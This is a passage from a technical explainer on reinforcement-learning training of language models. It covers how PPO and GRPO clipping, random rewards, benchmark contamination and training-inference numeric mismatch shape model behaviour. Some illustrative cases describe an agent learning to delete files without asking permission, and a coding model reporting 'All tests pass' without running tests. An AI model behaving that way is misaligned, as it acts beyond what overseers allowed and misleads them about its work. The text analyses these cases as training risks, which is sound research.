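If the strategy takes 17 or more equally likely decisions, each one is so probable that the clip's upper limit never applies. These figures are upper bounds. The actual change can be smaller because training pushes the logits of common tokens up only weakly, and failed attempts that open the same directory push them down. The model also has to sample the strategy before training can reinforce it. With 16 responses per prompt, a strategy that has a 5% chance of appearing in each response is missing from 44% of the groups.

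The clip therefore slows the growth of behaviours that depend on one unlikely word, good or bad. A model that rarely checks its work may need to write "Wait" before it does so, and one that rarely admits failure may need to write "Unfortunately". A shortcut that needs one unusual command would also grow slowly. Slow growth can still add up over many updates. Yu and colleagues found almost no checking or backtracking early in their run, but later the model was writing phrases like "However, wait a moment". The clip slows a strategy made of common tokens much less, even though the strategy's overall probability may be just as low.

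Clipping a single ratio for the whole response treats the two cases more alike. A response's probability is the probability of its strategy times the probability of that response given the strategy. If a strategy becomes six times as likely and nothing else changes, every response that uses it also becomes six times as likely, no matter which tokens account for the increase.

GSPO clips whole responses based on the geometric mean of their token ratios. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this average stays very close to 1, so GSPO's published ε is around 0.0001. With PPO's ε of 0.2, the clip would never take effect. At GSPO's ε, a 1,000-token response can become about 11% more likely before it loses its gradient. A 10,000-token response can become 2.7 times as likely, so the limit is looser for long responses.

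In a successful response, tokens that were already likely keep their gradient through every step of the update, while rare tokens tend to lose theirs early. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* measured this shift in a 7-billion-parameter model. Rare tokens produced much larger gradients than common ones when the policy was close to the behaviour policy. As the two policies moved apart, the clip removed most of the rare tokens' contribution, and common tokens dominated the gradient. Late in a long update, a successful response therefore mostly reinforces what the model already tends to do, which could entrench a habit that didn't contribute to the reward.

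A common habit can also weaken within the clip range. Suppose an agent asks for permission before deleting files 99% of the time. In one run it deletes files without asking and earns a high reward. That choice had a probability of 0.01, so its sample stops raising the probability at 0.012. In another run the agent asks and then fails for an unrelated reason. GRPO gives the asking token a negative advantage along with the rest of the response, and its sample can keep lowering the probability of asking until it reaches 0.79. The agent then skips the question 21% of the time, up from 1%.

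The push on the asking token's logit is weak at first, at 0.01 times the advantage, because the token's probability is almost 1. By the time that probability has fallen to 0.8, the push is about 16 times as strong. In most batches, successful runs in which the agent also asked would cancel much of the push. The probability is likely to erode when asking actually lowers the reward, for example because the question takes time or the training environment has no user to answer it.

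Under DPPO with a TV limit of 0.2, the sample that skipped the question could raise the probability of skipping from 1% to 21% in one update, so the rule that allows larger increases for useful rare words also allows them for this choice. The KL version would stop the same increase at about 8%. It would also keep the failed run from pushing the probability of asking below 0.92.

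## Can clipping amplify a behaviour that the reward does not favour?

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell whether a behaviour spread because it earned reward or because clipping amplified it. Random rewards separate the two causes. If a coin toss decides whether a response gets a reward of 1 or 0, the reward does not depend on the response, so any consistent drift in the policy must come from the algorithm.

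### What the clip does to coin tosses

With coin-toss rewards, a response's advantage in GRPO is positive or negative by chance and zero on average. Without the clip, the upward and downward pushes on a token cancel out over many samples. The clip upsets this balance because it removes only the upward pushes when the token's probability ratio is above the upper limit, and only the downward pushes when the ratio is below the lower limit.

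Suppose a model starts 65% of its solutions with code and 35% with plain language. Partway through an update, chance has shifted this split. The table shows the weight of a plain-language sample when its advantage is +1 or −1.

| Plain-language share now | Ratio | Weight if the advantage is +1 | Weight if the advantage is −1 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 1.23 | 0 | −1.23 | −0.61 |
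| 35% | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 27% | 0.77 | +0.77 | 0 | +0.39 |

The clip pulls the share of plain language back towards 35% from both sides, but the downward pull is stronger because a sample's weight grows with its ratio. The average push on the logit, which includes a factor of 1 minus the token's probability, is −0.35 at 43% and +0.28 at 27%. For a token that started at 1%, the downward pull at the same two ratios would be about 1.6 times as strong as the upward one. The code samples stay inside the clip range in all three rows, so their pushes cancel. The share of plain language should therefore fall over many updates, although code earns no more reward.

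### Why entropy falls

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues worked out how this affects entropy. Their formula is easiest to follow in terms of a token's surprise, which is −ln of its probability. Entropy is the average surprise. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each, the common token has a surprise of 0.11, each rare token has 4.6, and the entropy is 0.56. Entropy rises when a token with above-average surprise becomes more likely, and falls when that token becomes less likely.

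For one small gradient step, the change in entropy in a given state is proportional to the sum of three terms:

- **Reward:** the average of A × (surprise − entropy) over all tokens.
- **Clip-low:** plus |A| × (surprise − entropy), for tokens with a negative advantage and a ratio below the lower limit.
- **Clip-high:** minus A × (surprise − entropy), for tokens with a positive advantage and a ratio above the upper limit.

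Each token's weight in the two clipping terms is proportional to how often it occurs. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it ignores effects that shrink with the square of the learning rate. It applies to the natural policy gradient, a method that adjusts probabilities directly. The paper also derives a similar formula for the ordinary policy gradient.

With random rewards, the reward term is zero and only the clipping terms remain. Their signs depend on whether the clipped tokens are more surprising than average. If they are, the upper limit lowers entropy by removing updates that would make rare tokens more likely, and the lower limit raises entropy by removing updates that would make them less likely.

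To show that clipped tokens are usually the surprising ones, Park and colleagues assume that one token dominates each choice. That token's probability is already so high that its ratio cannot reach the upper limit, so any token whose ratio exceeds the limit must be one of the rarer ones. Other conditions in the theorem keep the dominant token's ratio from falling below the lower limit. The strictest condition depends on vocabulary size and, for 150,000 tokens, requires the dominant token to have a probability of at least about 0.987.

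Many choices in a language model's output are that lopsided, but far from all. When Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.99 in 63% of the states the model visited at the start, and in 86% after 360 training steps. So the theorem leaves out a sizeable share of states, including those where the probability is spread over several continuations. The experiments matter more than the proof because these states contribute most of the entropy.

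### Tests of the entropy effect

Park and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on random rewards with different clip ranges. As the theory predicts, tightening the upper limit lowered entropy and tightening the lower limit raised it. With both limits at the usual 20%, the upper limit had the larger effect, so entropy fell. The coin-toss table suggests that this is because a rare token's logit has to rise by only 0.18 to reach a ratio of 1.2 but fall by 0.22 to reach 0.8, and because the pull is stronger above the range than below it.

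Entropy also fell under random rewards in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. It stayed roughly constant in a model with freshly initialised weights, whose probabilities are nearly uniform. This shows that the drift depends on preferences acquired in pretraining.

The theory assumes that each state has its own parameters, whereas a language model shares its parameters across all states. To check whether this matters, the researchers took one ordinary gradient step with a 3-billion-parameter model and true rewards, then made four copies of the model and its optimiser. They gave each copy the same second step with a different combination of the upper and lower clipping limits. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006, a net fall of about 0.0009 in a single gradient step. Because only the limits differed between the copies, this is the most direct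 evidence that clipping causes the change.

True rewards also lower entropy, because they suppress reasoning that leads to wrong answers. Without the clip's upper limit, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under true ones. The clip is therefore one of at least two causes of the fall in entropy during ordinary training.

Park and colleagues also switched off each limit while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with true rewards. The table shows averages over four benchmarks and three runs.

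| Clipping | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Removing the upper limit left average accuracy about the same, but the model solved a wider range of problems. The results varied a lot between runs, so the differences are only suggestive. In a separate test of 15 clip ranges, entropy was strongly associated with the share of problems solved at least once but had no clear relationship with average accuracy. A model can therefore lose variety, including rare approaches that training might otherwise have reinforced, without a drop in average accuracy.

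### A 21-point gain from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reported that falling entropy can do much more than make a model's wording more uniform. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. Training it using GRPO with coin-toss rewards raised its accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards.

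A behaviour called code reasoning spread during this training. The model writes a Python program in its solution and then predicts its output, although it has no way to run the program. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. With random rewards, the share with code eventually reached 95.6%.

A shift to code could explain about half of the gain. If every response used code and those responses stayed 60.9% accurate, overall accuracy would rise by 11.5 points. Making the model begin every answer by saying it would use Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. Other habits may account for the rest of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math often repeats itself, and rewarding it only for avoiding repetition also raised its accuracy.

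Random rewards did not help models without a useful habit to amplify. Several Llama and OLMo models wrote no code and gained little or got worse. An instruction-tuned OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its responses, but was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without it. This fits the idea that the algorithm amplifies behaviour that is already common, whether or not it works.

Shao and colleagues attribute this amplification to clipping. In their derivation, as in the coin-toss calculation, the expected gradient is zero when the ratio is inside the clip range and pushes the ratio back towards the range when it is outside. They argue that clipping favours common tokens because rare ones reach the upper limit much sooner.

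Their test of this explanation removed the clip in three ways:

- They deleted it from the program, which took eight gradient steps on each batch of responses.
- They enlarged the minibatch to include the whole batch, so that each update had a single gradient step.
- They sampled fewer responses, which also left a single gradient step per update.

With the clip, random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points, and both code use and the average probability of the sampled tokens went up. Without it, no version improved reliably, and code use did not rise in the same way over 650 training steps.

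The result is weaker than it looks, because the three versions behaved very differently when repeated with other random seeds. The runs with a single gradient step per update stayed within a narrow range, but they took only an eighth as many gradient steps. The runs without the clip varied widely, and some of them reached high accuracy. Clipping made the gain more consistent in these experiments, but the gain sometimes occurred without it.

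The first version of *Spurious Rewards*, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 revision makes a firmer claim about clipping bias and adds that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### The case against clipping as the cause

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same model, learning rate, group size and clip range, and reached the opposite conclusion. In several runs with random rewards, accuracy sometimes fell with the clip and often rose without it. The clip affected only about 0.1% of tokens on average, and never more than 0.2%.

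They support this with a bound showing that, in their training settings, the unclipped part of the objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the part that the upper limit changes. They conclude that the clip cannot supply a meaningful learning signal.

This bound doesn't rule out a slow drift, for two reasons. First, it compares values of the objective, whereas training follows the gradient. When a token has a ratio of 1.21 and a positive advantage A, clipping changes the objective by only 0.01 × A but removes the token's entire gradient. Second, the bound compares sizes but not directions. Under random rewards, the unclipped part has no preferred direction, so its updates largely cancel over time, while a bias adds up in the same direction. Random steps add up in proportion to the square root of their number, so if the random part of each step were 17 times as large as the bias,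 the bias would catch up after about 17², or roughly 290, steps.

The low share of clipped tokens is a better argument. If 99.8% of tokens never reach a limit, clipping can change much only over a long run or through unusually influential tokens. A token that determines whether the model writes code or plain language could be that influential, since it affects the rest of the response. Neither team measured how often such tokens were clipped.

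Chen and colleagues agree that clipping lowers entropy. In their runs, entropy fell steadily with the clip and rose without it. Their theory explains the rise. In a choice between two options, unclipped training on random rewards tends to lower entropy when the more likely option has a probability below 0.824, and to raise it when the probability is higher. Language models often strongly favour one option, so random rewards alone can spread out their probabilities. Clipping opposes this, and Chen and colleagues see it mainly as a way to keep training stable.

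Their best evidence that random rewards can raise accuracy without clipping comes from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained earlier on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without any clip, random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 training steps. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that clipping helps keep training stable. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a similar collapse with true rewards, when a basic policy-gradient method trained on old samples without clipping. Widening the clip range to ratios from 0.4 to 3, rather than removing the clip, sped up learning and kept it stable in all but one of the settings.

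Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less harm to stronger models. If 12 of 16 responses are correct, an ideal reward would give the correct ones a total advantage of 12 × (1 − 12/16) = 3, before dividing by the standard deviation. Random rewards give them zero on average, so the expected loss is 3. If 8 are correct, the loss is 4. This may explain why training is smoother for stronger models, but it doesn't explain why they improve, because the formula measures only how much useful signal is lost. The formula also gives a loss of only 1.75 when 2 of the 16 responses are correct, which implies that random rewards would do nearly as little harm to a very weak model as to a very strong one.

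Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that PPO and GRPO could considerably raise or lower a model's reasoning performance under random rewards, while simpler methods barely changed it. They also tested GRPO on a bandit problem without language, in which an agent makes a single choice and immediately gets a reward. GRPO drifted towards choices that were already likely, but the basic policy gradient did not. This supports a bias in the algorithm, although clipping may not be the cause, because GRPO also differs from the basic policy gradient in dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation.

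### Memorised answers and low starting scores

A drift towards common behaviour explains how random rewards could change a model, but not why its score should rise. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the benchmark was contaminated, meaning that its problems and answers were in the model's pretraining data.

When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, Qwen reproduced none of the missing text and answered 2% correctly. A model that can complete half of a test from memory may need only a small change in behaviour to recall more answers.

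Wu and colleagues then trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. True rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Shao and colleagues similarly found that most of the gains from uninformative rewards disappeared on the AIME 2025 competition, whose questions are newer than the models. The competition has only 30 questions, however, so a difference of a point or two means little.

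In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this recall inside the model. During training on incorrect rewards, the model became better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer together, while Llama became worse at both. By changing the strength of certain neurons in the middle layers, they could also raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated problems. This is good evidence that training made stored answers easier to retrieve, but it doesn't identify which part of the algorithm did so.

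A low starting score inflated the gain as well. Wu and colleagues found that the base Qwen model scores much worse when its input is in the official chat format, and that training on various rewards mostly raised it to the score it already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that papers reporting such gains often gave lower starting scores than the official releases or standardised evaluations. Some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, so they are not fully comparable with the papers' starting scores.

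In an appendix, Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text before each problem, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training. This 19.4-point gain is almost as large as the gain from training with random rewards. The model could already solve these problems, and small changes to its input or behaviour were enough to make it do so.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems and several OLMo-2 checkpoints from different points in pretraining. They trained two of these checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the responses came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one only 0.6. In one run, the later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80%.

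A steady bias should produce similar gains in most runs, so this spread suggests that chance plays a large part. A few lucky tosses may reinforce a useful way of answering that the newer copy is better able to build on. The prompt matters too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run.

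*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes the dispute as open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. That seems right for the gain in accuracy. If a meaningless paragraph can move the baseline by 19 points, a difference in prompts might be enough to make two teams find opposite effects of clipping. The evidence for the drift itself is much stronger. It comes from theory, the matched gradient steps and runs with several families of models, and the main critics of clipping bias also found that clipping lowers entropy.

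### Habits that earn no reward

The random-reward result also applies to ordinary training, because many of a model's habits don't affect its score. Suppose a coding model ends 70% of its reports with "All tests pass", whether or not it ran them, and the grader looks only at the code. If the sentence is equally common in good and bad solutions, its advantage is positive or negative by chance. Clipping should then make the sentence slightly more common, along with any other majority habit that the grader ignores. No one seems to have tested this prediction directly on a habit such as false reporting.

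A clear reward signal can probably overcome this drift. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with true rewards, code use rose sharply at first, then gradually declined as the model got better at solving problems in plain language. The reward would not correct the false claim about tests in this way, because the grader does not check it. If the claim were more common in successful solutions, the reward would reinforce it directly, and that effect could be much larger than the clip's.

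A wider upper limit on the ratio weakens the drift. With fresh samples and one gradient step per batch, the clip never takes effect, so it causes no drift. Noise in the rewards can still change how often the behaviour occurs, but it doesn't systematically push towards the version that is already common.

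## What do stale and mismatched samples do to an update?

A stale sample comes from a behaviour policy that differs from the policy now being trained. Language-model training nearly always involves some staleness. Even a run that takes one gradient step per batch can have it, because the generation and training software rarely compute exactly the same probabilities.

### Three sources of staleness

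PPO's ratio was designed to handle the staleness that comes from reusing a batch. Each gradient step moves the policy, so the samples used last are the most out of date. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* uses this to explain a contradiction between two earlier results. One team found that training works best on only the most uncertain tokens, which mostly have low probabilities. Another found that training only on low-probability tokens is slow and works poorly. The first team took 16 gradient steps per batch, enough for the clip to remove the noisiest rare tokens, while the second took 2, so these tokens still dominated the gradient.

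Asynchronous training also produces stale samples. A model writes one token after another, so extra hardware can't shorten the wait for a long response. Some systems therefore generate and train at the same time, and the responses come from an older version of the model than the one being trained. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that several versions may even write parts of the same response. The program then has to store each token's probability when it is generated, because recalculating them all with one old version would give the wrong denominators for the ratios.

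Su and colleagues extend their convergence theorem to asynchronous training. The delay adds penalty terms to the bound, and the value network's learning rate must stay below a limit that depends on the delay. These conditions are sufficient for the bound, so a run that breaks them won't necessarily fail.

The third source is arithmetic. Most training programs generate text with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate training engine. The engines load the same parameters but add numbers in different orders and round intermediate results differently. Many developers use BF16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range but low precision. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. If two engines round the same logit to neighbouring multiples, the token's odds differ by about 13%.

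Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of engine on identical parameters and found extreme cases in which one engine gave a token a probability of 1 and the other gave it 0. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference was small in a GRPO run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but that the largest difference in log-probability came close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote "The problem states that", but the training engine's most likely continuation after "states" was a colon and a line break.

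Zheng and colleagues separate this mismatch from changes in the policy by splitting each importance ratio into two factors. Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.10, and the training engine gives it 0.12 with the same parameters. After a few gradient steps, the training engine gives it 0.15. The full ratio is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, the product of a factor of 1.2 from the difference between engines and 1.25 from training.

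### What the ratio corrects

Even an exactly computed ratio corrects only for the choice at one token, not for the chance of having reached that token. In the earlier joke example, suppose the old policy jokes 10% of the time at each point and the new policy jokes 30% of the time. Every joke then has a ratio of 3, but the closing joke's ratio doesn't account for the new policy being three times as likely to have opened with a joke.

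A full-sequence ratio, the product of all the token ratios in a response, corrects for both. For a response with two jokes, it is 3 × 3 = 9. Zheng and colleagues show that weighting tokens one at a time amounts to replacing this product with 1 plus the sum of the individual changes, which is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The two-joke response, which earns −3, therefore gets too little weight, and this accounts for 0.12 of the 0.20 by which the surrogate overestimated the gain from that update.

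The approximation is accurate when the ratios are very close to 1. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. If each has a ratio of 1.05, the product is about 131 and the approximation gives 6.

Qi and colleagues derive the exact error in their work on DPPO. For each token, they multiply the response's reward, the token's ratio minus 1, and 1 minus the product of all later ratios. The error is the sum of these terms over a response's tokens, averaged over the old policy's responses. A response's last token adds nothing because no tokens follow it. An early token can add a lot, since the product of hundreds of later ratios may be far from 1.

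The full-sequence ratio would remove this error, but it is extremely noisy. Li and Liu (2025) show that it is unbiased and that its variance can grow exponentially with response length. For example, suppose each token's ratio is 1.05 or 0.95 with equal probability, independently of the others. The full-sequence ratio then averages exactly 1 at any length, but its distribution becomes more uneven as the response gets longer.

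| Tokens in the response | Variance of the full ratio | Responses with a ratio above 3 | Their share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 7% | 54% |
| 4,000 | about 22,000 | 3% | 89% |

At 1,000 tokens, the median response has a weight of only 0.29, and 7% of the responses supply more than half of the total weight. In a batch of 512, the gradient would depend mostly on about 35 responses, and chance would largely determine which ones.

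### Clipped before any learning

PPO's ratio divides each token's new probability by its old one, which can come from either the training engine or the inference engine. If the training engine recomputes the old probability, every ratio starts at 1, which hides the mismatch because the samples still came from the inference engine. If the program uses the probability that the inference engine recorded, the ratio includes the mismatch, so some ratios are already far from 1 before the first gradient step.

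Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, analyse what clipping does in the second case. Their Proposition 3 concerns a weight that the program caps on both sides, between 1 − c and 1 + c. It bounds the resulting error in the gradient by

largest advantage × G × average over situations of [sum over tokens of max(0, |p_train − p_inf| − c × p_inf)]

Here p_train and p_inf are the token's probabilities in the training and inference engines, and G is the maximum length of the gradient of ln π. Only the part of a disagreement that exceeds the cap contributes to the bound. With c = 0, meaning no correction, the sum equals twice the TV between the engines. When c is at least the largest deviation of any ratio from 1, the bound is zero.

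Suppose the inference engine gives "Wait" a probability of 0.10 and the training engine gives it 0.13, with all other tokens sharing the rest in unchanged proportions. Without a correction, the absolute differences between the two engines' probabilities sum to 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06. With c = 0.2, the correction caps the ratio at 1.2, so "Wait" counts as 0.12 instead of 0.13. The other tokens have a ratio of 0.967, which is below the cap, so they count correctly. The sum falls to 0.01.

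PPO's own clip is harsher because it removes a sample's gradient instead of capping its weight. The table shows how far a token's training-engine probability can move, in the direction its advantage favours, before the sample loses its gradient.

| Inference engine | Training engine | Ratio before learning | Room to rise (positive advantage) | Room to fall (negative advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
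| 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.3 | none | 38% |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 9% | 27% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 71% | none |

Before training begins, the token in the first row already has no gradient in every successful response, while failed responses push its probability down with a weight of 1.3 times their advantage. If the token appears equally often in good and bad responses, the clip will make it less likely. If the engines disagree about this token in the same way every time, the push will recur at every update. The clip has the opposite effect on the token in the last row.

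To measure how common such disagreements are, Wu and Xu ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 questions and compared the probability of each answer's first token with a high-precision reference. When the inference engine used BF16, about 12% of sampled tokens had a ratio more than 0.05 away from 1, but only 0.2% to 0.3% fell outside a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. Rounding the model's weights to 8 bits, so that generation uses fewer computing resources, raised the share outside the clip range to 10.7%. With FP16, a 16-bit format with more precision and less range than BF16, no tokens fell outside the clip range.

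The BF16 figure is about as large as the 0.1% to 0.2% of tokens that the clip affected in Chen and colleagues' random-reward runs. If a program takes its ratio denominators from the inference engine, rounding could cause much of the clipping that seems to come from learning.

The disagreements also cluster at close decisions. Across Wu and Xu's FP16 configurations and their standard BF16 ones, the most likely token changed only on the 39 of 500 questions where the top two tokens were nearly tied. Whether to refuse a request might be one such close decision, so an average over all tokens can understate how much the mismatch affects a particular tendency. Wu and Xu studied only the first token of each answer from a single model and ran no reinforcement learning, so training experiments are needed to measure how much damage the mismatch does.

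### Training runs that collapse

The cleanest experiment is in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, which introduces VeXact, an inference engine that computes exactly the same probabilities as the training engine. The paper compares two runs that differ only in their inference engine. Both train a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with the basic policy gradient, taking one gradient step per batch, so neither batch reuse nor clipping can affect the comparison.

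| | Training reward | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact, final | 0.753 | 0.534 |

Mismatch alone can therefore ruin a training run. PPO's clip did not prevent this in a second experiment, which trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. With VeXact, training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed ratio denominators, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. Using the inference engine's recorded probabilities as denominators avoided the final collapse, but reward still fell to about 0.4.

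Staleness from repeated gradient steps adds to the problem. Zheng and colleagues studied both effects in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which activates only a few of its sub-networks, or experts, for each token. These models are especially sensitive to mismatch because a small rounding difference can activate a different expert. To make the test hard, they generated text in 8-bit precision and trained in BF16.

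With one gradient step per batch, the basic policy gradient was stable as long as it weighted each token by the ratio of its probabilities under the two engines. Without that ratio, training collapsed quickly and entropy dropped sharply. With two or four gradient steps per batch, training collapsed early without both clipping and routing replay, which makes the training engine activate the same experts as during the rollout. So clipping protects against staleness caused by training, but it can't repair a mismatch between engines.

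Zheng and colleagues trained synchronously, but several gradient steps on one batch and a lag in generation both leave the policy newer than the one that generated its samples. There is less evidence on long lags. EPIC outperformed GSPO on samples from a much older policy, which suggests that the choice of correction matters when the lag is long.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that in failed runs of agents that call tools, most of the clipped tokens were formatting symbols, such as angle brackets, and not words with meaning. The agent's output gradually stopped following the required format, so its tool calls failed. By step 247, it was describing a symptom as "worsened by eating and improved by eating". The agent had previously followed the format reliably, and nothing in the reward favoured abandoning it. The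 paper attributes the breakdown to noisy ratios on symbols that recur constantly.

The amount of mismatch can also change during training. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model whose performance collapsed at around step 300, just as the disagreement between its two engines rose. Cutting the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 kept the disagreement small. The learning rate can't change how an engine rounds, so training must have moved the parameters to values where the same rounding errors have larger effects. Response length may contribute. About 100 steps into training, the average response grew from 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, and the error bound that Zhang and colleagues derive for the gradient grows with the square of the length. Their remedy is to halve the learning rate repeatedly, starting some time after this jump,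 until it reaches a tenth of its original value.

### What each remedy leaves out

Most remedies limit the influence of the samples that differ most from the current policy, but the remedies vary in which behaviour they discard and which errors they leave.

| Remedy | Learns less from | Does not correct |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated token ratios | Tokens much likelier in the training engine than in the inference engine | The chance of reaching each token |
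| Masked response ratios | Whole responses with a large ratio, especially long ones | The bias from leaving those responses out |
| GSPO | Whole responses past its limit | Engine mismatch, or the chance of reaching each token |
| Matching precision | Nothing | Staleness from gradient steps and lag |

Yao and colleagues proposed truncation, which weights each token by its training-engine probability divided by its inference-engine probability, up to a cap. Other teams have set the cap at 3 or 5. If a token has a probability of 0.20 in the training engine and 0.02 in the inference engine, its ratio is 10, but its weight is only 3 or 5. The cap therefore weakens learning from tokens that the inference engine rarely generates but the training engine would generate often. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, which develops the idea further, reports that truncation stabilises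 training even when the inference engine uses heavily compressed weights.

The ratio can also be too small to correct a bad output, and a cap on large ratios doesn't change that. Suppose the inference engine often writes a false assurance to which the training engine gives almost no probability. The ratio is then close to zero, so a negative advantage does little to suppress the assurance. Users would still see it, because they usually talk to the model through an inference engine.

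*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and Fu, 2025) describes collapse as a vicious cycle and favours corrections for whole responses. Masking weights a response by its full ratio if that ratio is below a threshold, and discards the response otherwise. In the example with ratios of 1.05 and 0.95, masking 1,000-token responses at a threshold of 3 would discard 7% of the responses and 54% of the weight. The discarded responses are those the current policy is much more likely to produce than the behaviour policy was. Masking therefore removes the evidence about whatever the policy has recently started to do more often, whether good or bad.

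Masking can also apply to single tokens. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) lists several methods that do this, including IcePop, which filters out tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two engines. Given Wu and Xu's results, such filters would probably remove tokens most often at close decisions. If a model is equally likely to admit an error or hide it, training would sometimes skip the token that determines which it does.

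GSPO gives every token in a response the same weight, the geometric mean of the token ratios, as *HISPO* (2026) explains. For 100 tokens with a ratio of 1.05 each, that weight is 1.05, while the full-sequence ratio is about 131. Using the mean removes most of the variance, but also the correction for the probability of reaching each token. GSPO's limit is so tight that in a 1,000-token response, a single token with a ratio of 1.2 can reach it even if the others stay at 1, and the other 999 tokens then lose their gradient too. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) makes both criticisms more generally, arguing that GSPO obscures which tokens deserve credit and that tight limits can hold back learning.

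Matching the training and inference engines avoids discarding any data. Qi, Liu and colleagues, who later developed DPPO, tested this in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025). Switching both engines from BF16 to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 solvable problems, which they later reused for DPPO. A sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on these problems. Each update used 8 responses to each of 64 problems and took 4 gradient steps. Where two figures appear, they come from two different training programs.

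| Method | Precision | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with truncated token ratios | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with masked response ratios | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic policy gradient with full ratios | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

GSPO stayed stable for longer in BF16 than truncation did, although it does not use the inference engine's probabilities. In FP16, the differences between the algorithms almost disappeared. The simplest algorithm worked because the full-sequence ratio, which was very noisy in BF16, stayed close to 1.

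Zhang and colleagues got nearly the opposite ranking with their 4-billion-parameter model. Truncated token ratios were the only ratio correction that prevented collapse. Most of the others delayed it, and training then collapsed more completely than with no correction. Switching to FP16 did not prevent collapse either. The two teams used different models, problem sets and run lengths, so the ranking seems to depend on the setting. FP16 may also be less practical for very large models, because its narrow range makes overflows more likely and many developers want to generate text in even lower precision to save money.

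Routing replay distorts the gradient in mixture-of-experts models, because the training engine computes it using the experts selected during the rollout instead of those the current model would select. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, replaying the inference engine's selections worked best with four or eight gradient steps per batch. With two steps, it did worse than replaying the selections the training engine made before the update, probably because the distortion outweighed the benefit.

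### Slower, noisier or biased?

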